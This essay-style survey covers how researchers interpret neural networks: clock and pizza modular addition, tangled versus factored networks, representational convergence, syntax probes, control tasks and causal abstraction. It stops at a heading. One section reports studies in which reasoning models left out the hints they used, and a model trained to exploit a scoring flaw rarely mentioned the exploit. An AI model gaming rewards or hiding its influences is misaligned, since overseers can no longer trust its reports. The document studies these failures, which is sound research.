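English verbs agree with their subjects, so a language model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Researchers have used many such sentences to test whether networks identify the subject. The results vary with the sentence. According to Prasad and colleagues, an earlier study found that LSTMs performed close to chance on "The farmer that the parents love swims" and slightly better on "The farmer that loves the parents swims".

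LSTMs succeed on enough long-distance cases that some researchers credited them with a grasp of sentence structure, while others suspected shortcuts that ignore it. To find out, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied single units inside a network in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Each unit holds one number that the network updates as it reads. The study used ablation, which means switching units off to see how the network's performance changes.

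The researchers found that two units, which they called number units, were mainly responsible for carrying information about whether the subject was singular or plural across a long distance. Other units partly controlled these two, and the researchers showed independently that the controlling units track syntactic structure. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) explains how the units work together. The activity of one syntax unit follows the connection between the main subject and its verb across many kinds of sentence. Signals of this kind let the number units store the subject's number when the subject appears and release it when the verb is due. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the number units would have to keep the plural stored past the singular noun "cabinet".

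In this case the behavioural conclusion was broadly right, since the network does use information about structure to choose the verb. But the verb choices alone could not have shown that two units carry most of this information, because a network that spread it over hundreds of units could make the same choices. The discovery also suggests a new behavioural test, because a network with only a few units for this purpose may fail when it has to store two grammatical numbers at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", it must store the plural number of "keys" until it reaches "are", and also the singular number of "man" until it reaches "holds", despite the plural "cabinets" in between.

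Researchers have started to combine the two approaches in multilingual models. When a Spanish sentence primes an English one, the model may use one mechanism for both languages or two that influence each other. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a way to tell which. The researchers find the part of the activations that controls a syntactic choice in one language, then change that part while the model processes another language. If the second language's syntax changes too, this is evidence that the languages share the mechanism.

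## Networks that give the same answers by different internal means

Two neural networks trained on the same examples can learn different procedures without anyone choosing them, whereas a programmer decides whether an adding program carries digits or looks up sums. Researchers have studied such differences between networks most closely in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

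### The clock and the pizza

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this procedure the clock and reported that similar networks use a different one, the pizza. The paper's networks added modulo 59, but the procedures are easier to follow modulo 12.

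A network that uses the clock takes three steps:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* goes at an angle of 30*a* degrees, and the network stores the point's coordinates, cos 30*a*° and sin 30*a*°.
2. It finds the point at the sum of the two angles by multiplying coordinates, since cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar formula gives the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a logit of cos 30°(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is largest for the right answer.

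For 10 + 5, the angles are 300° and 150°. They add up to 450°, the same direction as 90°, which is the angle for 3. The logit is 1 for 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

The pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication in step 2. The network averages the two points to get their midpoint, then doubles the midpoint's angle, *t*. It can do the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. The approximation is exact at 45° and gives 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5°.

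| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled direction | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 45° | 0.97 | 90° | 3 |
| 10 + 5 | 225° | 0.26 | 450°, or 90° | 3 |
| 1 + 7 | none | 0 | none | undetermined |
| 2 + 8 | none | 0 | none | undetermined |

The midpoints for 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 are on opposite sides of the centre but on the same line through it, so doubling their angles gives the same result. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

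The pizza's logit for the answer *c* is

|cos 15°(*a* − *b*)| × cos 30°(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the second is the clock's logit. The right answer's logit is therefore 0.13 above the next highest for 1 + 2 but only 0.03 above it for 10 + 5. When the numbers are exactly opposite each other, all the logits are zero.

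Zhong and colleagues found that networks make up for this weakness by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when they kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. A clock network with three circles still got every sum right.

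### What the logits reveal

Both complete networks answered every sum correctly, so an observer who sees only their answers can't tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues used two measures that can:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input points. In the pizza only the average of the points matters, so changing either has the same effect and the measure is close to 100 per cent. In the clock, the effect of changing one point depends on the other.
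- Distance irrelevance tests whether the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. The researchers group the sums by this difference, measure how much the logit varies within each group, and divide the average by the variation among all sums. A low value points to the pizza.

| | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
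| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Measuring gradient symmetricity requires access to the network's internals, but measuring distance irrelevance requires only the logits. An observer who sees the logits can therefore distinguish the two networks, even though their answers are the same. However, the logits don't identify a particular circuit. Zhong and colleagues proved that a class of calculations that treat the two inputs alike all make the logits depend on the inputs' difference in the same way, so they defined the pizza algorithm by its logits rather than by a particular set of steps.

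The design of the network influenced which pattern appeared. Zhong and colleagues varied how far a network could adjust its attention, from not at all to fully. Networks with little adjustable attention mostly showed the pizza pattern, and those with more showed the clock pattern. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of adjustability. Some networks seemed to combine the two patterns. Many learned neither, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for placing the numbers on circles.

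### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one general plan, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 determine its remainder modulo 12. For example, 10 + 5 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with these remainders is 3, so 10 + 5 equals 3 modulo 12.

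The modulus 59 is prime, so it can't be split up this way, but a network can still narrow down the answer approximately. Each neuron responds to a range of neighboring numbers on one of the circles, and the ranges from several circles overlap most at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) shows that in two-layer networks, the angle at which each neuron affects the output equals the sum of the angles at which it responds to the two inputs.

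McCracken and colleagues present their algorithm as a template that very different clock and pizza circuits could implement. So their result doesn't contradict that of Zhong and colleagues, who described the networks in more detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice. They examined the first layer after attention, where a clock network should have points on a circle and a pizza network should have midpoints spread over a disc. They found a disc in both example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two numbers accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in a group of neurons that used the same circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

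This is good evidence that the supposed clock networks do not simply add angles in the attention layer. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the two designs differ strongly in gradient symmetricity, and that some neurons in networks with adjustable attention respond directly to the sum of the angles, as the clock requires.

They also trained a network that receives the two points side by side instead of averaged. It kept all four coordinates, which place each pair of numbers on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. These coordinates show which number came first, whereas the midpoint is the same for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same algorithm, because all the networks map a torus to a circle. However, once the numbers are on circles, modular addition is itself a map from a torus to a circle, so any network that gets the sums right computes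 that map. Saying that two networks use the same algorithm, at that level of description, therefore means little more than that they compute the same function.

Distance irrelevance can't distinguish the torus from the clock, because networks that use either one score high. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of 0.976 to 0.990 for newly trained networks, which rule out only the pizza. According to the same study, how well a formula fits is not reliable evidence on its own, since the clock's trigonometric functions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial logits generated by the pizza. The study therefore tested whether adding the pizza's functions improved the fit, and for the trained networks it hardly did.

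### The same picture from orderly and tangled networks

Researchers disagree about whether the internal differences between networks that do modular addition are large enough to matter. Such differences are much easier to see in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw the same skull.

Each network receives the position of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The researchers could also plot each neuron's activation at every position, and so see how the network builds up the skull.

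The first network draws a skull, though nobody set out to make one. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, and the site made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the same layout, started from random weights and used gradient descent, the standard training method, to reproduce the skull's colours, and the two pictures look identical.

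The skull is roughly symmetrical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and some neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output shows this symmetry, and the neurons show irregular patches that look little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation unified and factored, because it uses one mechanism for each regularity and keeps different features separate, and they call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

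They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Single weights in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the mouth or made one eye wink, while most of the skull stayed the same. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The two networks therefore give the same output when intact, but their outputs change differently when the networks are altered, as with the two adding programs.

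Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network might represent symmetry in combinations of neurons, which looking at neurons one by one would miss. They combined neurons in other ways and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still gave meaningful variations. They chose which weights to illustrate but published the results for all of them. Most of the comparison relies on people judging whether a picture looks orderly, and it covers only three pictures in depth.

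The experiment shows that a network's complete outputs can be symmetric without the network representing symmetry internally. It doesn't show that gradient descent always produces tangled networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds orderly solutions within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network alongside a second that compressed and reconstructed its activations, and rewarded the first for making this easy. The resulting network drew a Picbreeder butterfly with almost the same output but far more regular internal patterns. With the same method, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

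Researchers have also begun to test whether the internal difference has consequences. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of networks with identical outputs to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before when it learns something new.

### Whether large models are tangled too

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are tangled as well, but they call the evidence only suggestive, and much of it consists of outputs. In three out of three trials, GPT-3 correctly gave 9 as the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in three out of three it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues took this as clear evidence that the model used different procedures for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which they said could mean that it had acquired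 a single procedure or that it had several that all worked.

The conclusion about GPT-4 was right, but the one about GPT-3 has a similar weakness. A model could have a single procedure for adding and still fail when the question is about animals, for example because it misreads one of the numbers. Different success rates can therefore come from a shared mechanism that receives faulty inputs, just as identical outputs can come from different internals in the skull example.

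Studies of activations have had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and others which found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each valid only for certain numbers. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses one decimal addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours of the day, rather than a separate one for each. Large models may therefore be unified in some respects and fractured in others, and we can't predict which from the skull example.

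### Evidence that capable models come to represent data alike

Differences like those between the skull networks would be less of an obstacle if training usually led capable models to similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that it does, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and text are projections of the same underlying reality, and models approximate its structure more closely as they improve.

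Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked whether the items closest to a given item in one model were also the closest in the other. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this score reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

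Later tests produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. Suppose one model places a cat, a dog and a lorry at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so a measure based on nearest neighbours would give them a perfect score. A measure based on relative distances would give a lower score because those distances differ.

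Larger models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer models allow 576 comparisons, and two 48-layer models allow 2,304. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the items and recalculating the scores to find how much similarity to expect when there is no real match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that in their results, overall similarity mostly stopped growing with model size after the correction, while agreement about neighbours continued to grow.

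*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in overall similarity. If so, Gröger and colleagues' result neither refutes nor supports overall convergence.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. On a measure of overall similarity with a maximum of 1, untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity between models may therefore come from their shared design. However, untrained models could be alike because they pass on their inputs with little change, and trained models could be alike for other reasons, so the two scores don't show how much of the similarity comes from learning. The study also found that the similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on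 hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), activations for related topics clustered in three of four models, but those for synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models share information about which words occur in similar texts more than they share an understanding of meaning. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it notes no consensus on what the models are converging to. The best-supported conclusion, which is narrower than the original hypothesis, is that larger models agree more about which items are close to one another. It is unsettled whether they agree more about anything else.

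### What convergence would license

If models converge on similar internal representations, we could draw conclusions about a closed model from open ones, as Schiekiera and colleagues' results for nouns suggest. This would go further than linear identifiability, which covers only the final activations of models with equal output probabilities.

But we would learn only which things a model represents as similar, not how it uses those representations. If Zhong and colleagues are right, clock and pizza networks place numbers on the same kind of circle but add them in different ways. We would also need reason to think the closed model had similar training, since the skull networks had the same layout and outputs but different histories.

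Convergence would not show that models represent the world correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that different models may arrive at a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to the further claim that they recover the structure of reality. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, many models could learn to associate cows with grass, and their agreement would only be evidence of how cows are photographed.

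### A model's account of its own arithmetic

We can ask a language model how it reached its answer, which we can't do with the other networks here. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such explanation with the model's activations. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced which groups of activations influenced the answer.

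The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the two results give 95. Kumar and colleagues cite the first path as an example of a rule of thumb. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

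This explanation correctly describes how the program that carries digits gets 95, but not how Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The model had read many explanations of addition written by people, but it learned to do sums in a separate part of its training, where nothing required its procedure to match those explanations. A wrong answer would not easily have exposed the mismatch either. For example, an answer of 85 could come from a failure to carry or from an estimate of the size that was ten too low.

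### Planning a rhyme

The same study confirmed the inference from behaviour that the model had planned the last word of a couplet in advance. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line both rhymes and makes sense, which suggests planning. But the model could also have written it one word at a time and looked for a suitable rhyme only at the end, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

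The researchers found that activations associated with "rabbit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activations for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme.

The interventions showed that the model used information about a possible last word to choose the words in between.

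### How often models mention what influenced them

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after giving the answer. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These steps might be better evidence, because the model reads them as it continues and they can affect the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers looked for an acknowledgment of this in the chain of thought. They also allowed for switches that would have happened by chance.

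Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned them less often on harder questions. For hints that involved information obtained without authorisation, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings it mentioned the exploit in fewer than 2 per cent. A reader who relied on the chain of thought would have missed the main cause of the answers. Comparing prompts with and without a hint also uses outputs as evidence, but it is more reliable here than the model's own account because it measures the hint's effect directly.

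### Nisbett and Wilson on people

People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasons. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters asked.

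In another study, people who had memorised word pairs that included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They usually gave other reasons for the choice, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for reasons, they apply a general theory of what usually causes such judgements. As evidence, they noted that people's explanations tended to resemble the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying fits this pattern, because anyone who knew only the question and the answer would have guessed the same.

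K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report the information they are attending to, such as an intermediate result. They do much worse when asked later why they did something, because they have to infer the cause. On this view, the shoppers were poor at reporting the effect of position because they had never attended to it, but they could have reported which pair they were looking at.

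The distinction is only partly useful for language models. Asking a model how it added two numbers resembles the questions that Nisbett and Wilson asked. A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud, but the chains of thought that Chen and colleagues studied left out hints that were in the prompt. A model can use a hint without writing it down because it can read the prompt again at every step.

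A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model couldn't have reached it otherwise. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before it produces a token. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. An experimenter can test whether the model uses a written result by changing it and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes as the altered number implies, the model used that number. If the answer stays the same, the model either corrected the change or reached the answer in some other way.

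## Whether looking inside settles the matter

Researchers who can examine a network's activations must still choose a formalism, such as trees or logic gates, to describe them. Feldman and Toulmin's objection to Piaget can therefore apply to activations too. If any network's activations would fit a description of the chosen kind, a good fit is no evidence about the network being studied.

### Syntax trees in activations

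In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for syntax trees in the activations of language models. They used dependency trees, which connect words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet rust", for example, a common scheme called Universal Dependencies connects "keys" to "rust", "cabinet" and the first "the", and connects "cabinet" to "to" and the second "the".

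*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of steps between them in the tree. "Keys" and "rust" are four places apart in the sentence but one step apart in the tree. "Cabinet" and "rust" are next to each other in the sentence but two steps apart in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning's structural probe is a matrix **B** that transforms each word's activations **h**. A program adjusts the matrix until the squared distance

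‖**Bh**ᵢ − **Bh**ⱼ‖²

is as close as possible to the syntactic distance between words *i* and *j*. Squaring makes it possible to fit a tree. "Keys" is one step from "the", "cabinet" and "rust", which are two steps from one another. Two points that are each 1 away from "keys" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another. But if the three words lie 1 away from "keys" in directions at right angles, the squared distance between any two of them is 1² + 1² = 2, as required.

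Researchers recover a tree from these distances using Prim's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the word with the shortest connection to the tree built so far (*Derivational Probing*, 2025). The algorithm always produces a tree, even from random points, so getting a tree is not a discovery about the network. How well that tree agrees with the one linguists draw for a new sentence is informative, because the agreement could have been poor.

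Good agreement has more than one possible explanation. Words that are close together in a sentence tend to be close together in its tree, so a probe could do fairly well from word order alone. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on other cues. It tests how the probes are influenced by the distance between words in the sentence, their depth in the tree and how surprising they are.

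The choice of syntactic scheme also affects the result. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, connects "keys" to "to" and "to" to "cabinet", so "keys" and "cabinet" are two steps apart instead of one. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a comparison from 2020 in which the activations of BERT and ELMo, another early language model, fitted the first scheme better in most languages. This doesn't show that the networks use the first scheme, because its trees may simply be easier for a linear probe to recover. In the example, the longest path has three steps under the first scheme and four under the second.

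The same source reports that one linear probe could recover tree distances in all the languages tested from the activations of a multilingual version of BERT. A probe probably could not do this by memorising the words of one language. However, linguists had annotated all the languages in the same scheme, so the trees were partly alike before anyone looked at the network. Quine had the same worry about linguists finding subjects and predicates in every language.

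### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on both real and arbitrary labels. In one experiment the real labels were 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

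They ran a similar test on the connections in dependency trees. In the control task, each word followed one of three arbitrary rules, which connected it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. The results for the first layer of ELMo were:

| Task and probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
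|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Tree connections, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Tree connections, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary labels almost as well as parts of speech, and arbitrary connections slightly better than real ones. Its high scores on the real tasks are therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech but much worse at memorising arbitrary labels, so its success depends more on how the activations are organised.

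Hewitt and Liang also trained a linear probe on a network with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe identified 96.3 per cent of parts of speech correctly, compared with 96.6 per cent for a probe on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on the identity of each word. Accuracy alone could have led someone to conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

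*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control task is therefore a good test for memorisation but a poor one for other errors, such as using word order in place of syntax.

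*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on arbitrary labels depends only on the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, although another test had indicated that the method learned the least by itself. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same type of linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on arbitrary labels with ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent with the second, so the score also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning, but it does not measure the probe or the network alone.

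A control can also test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when inserted elsewhere, a procedure called patching. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so position alone can't explain their success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

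### Information that a network carries but does not use

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the property, but if selectivity is low, the probe may have exploited something else. Even high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) lists this as a separate problem for probing.

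Suppose one layer computes two numbers, one that is high when the subject is plural and one that is high when the sentence is in the past tense. If the next layer multiplies the second number by zero, the tense has no effect on the output. A linear probe trained on the two numbers can still identify the tense perfectly. It fails on a control task that assigns arbitrary labels to words, because the two numbers don't identify individual words. The control task tests what the probe can learn, but not whether later layers use that information.

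The machine that counts to six carries the parity of the number of *a*'s in the same way. Probes therefore need support from interventions, which test whether the network uses the information.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the most precise way to interpret interventions. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the activations.

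Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the task of comparing two pairs. A network receives four items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For A, B, C, C the answer is "no", because only the second pair matches. Two possible algorithms are:

- Left equality: the algorithm stores whether the first pair matches, then uses this and the second pair to find the answer.
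- First item: the algorithm stores a copy of the first item and works out the rest in one step.

To test them, researchers run the network on A, B, C, C and on D, D, E, F, whose first pair matches. From the second run, they take the activations that supposedly correspond to the stored variable and insert them into the first. If these activations store whether the first pair matches, the answer should change to "yes", since both pairs now count as matching. If they store a copy of the first item, the network should treat the input as D, B, C, C and still answer "no". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

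A network may spread a variable over many neurons. For example, it can store the sum and difference of formality and cheerfulness instead of storing each separately. Researchers therefore often convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert the result back. In a method called distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the conversion until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The results then depend more on the investigator's choice of mathematics, because the program may find a conversion that produces the right answers without showing how the network normally gets them.

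### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for certain kinds of explanation.

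One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks for "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", and answers 1 if either check succeeds:

| *a*, *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* but not *b* | *b* but not *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
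| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In one, they searched for circuits (parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed) and interpreted each unit as a logic gate. They found 85 error-free circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the other, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose activations matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

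A single unit can support several interpretations. Suppose a unit takes two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.4 when only *a* is 1, 0.6 when only *b* is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If we count activations above 0.2 as 1, the unit computes "*a* or *b*". With a threshold of 0.5 it copies *b*, and with a threshold of 0.8 it computes "*a* and *b*". The other units rule out some of these interpretations but often leave several.

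As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a network with two layers of 128 units, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

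The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network may really keep two copies of a value. A part that computes XOR in isolation also may not be the part that the whole network relies on. A stricter test would require the excluded parts to make no difference, and Méloux and colleagues recommend criteria of this kind. Two different algorithms also both passed the intervention test perfectly, and this finding is harder to dismiss.

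Méloux and colleagues considered whether it matters that a network can be explained in more than one way. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that does so reliably. But a researcher who claims that the network contains one algorithm rather than another needs a test that the other would fail. They doubted that choosing the explanation with the fewest parts would be enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

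Their networks were tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation had few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs, which could rule out many explanations, but it also has far more units from which to build them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about the conversion of activations into new coordinates. If the conversion can be any reversible function, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The theorem has five conditions:

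- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.
- The network performs the task correctly.

In outline, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated conversion can compute the value any algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the reverse conversion can produce activations that make the later layers output whatever answer the algorithm requires. The conversion, which the investigator added, then carries out the algorithm's steps, so the network need not contain them.

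Sutter and colleagues showed that programs can find such conversions in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, recording whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a complicated nonlinear conversion, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size when their weights were random. The two smallest models had not learned the task even after full training.

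Where a variable appeared to be located also depended on the conversion. In the network that compared pairs, linear conversions matched the left-equality algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which could suggest that the information was concentrated early in the network. Nonlinear conversions matched the algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer.

The match with the first-item algorithm was unsuccessful, staying at about 50 per cent. After further tests, the researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear conversion. The theorem guarantees that a perfect conversion exists, but not that a program can find it.

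### Restricting the conversion

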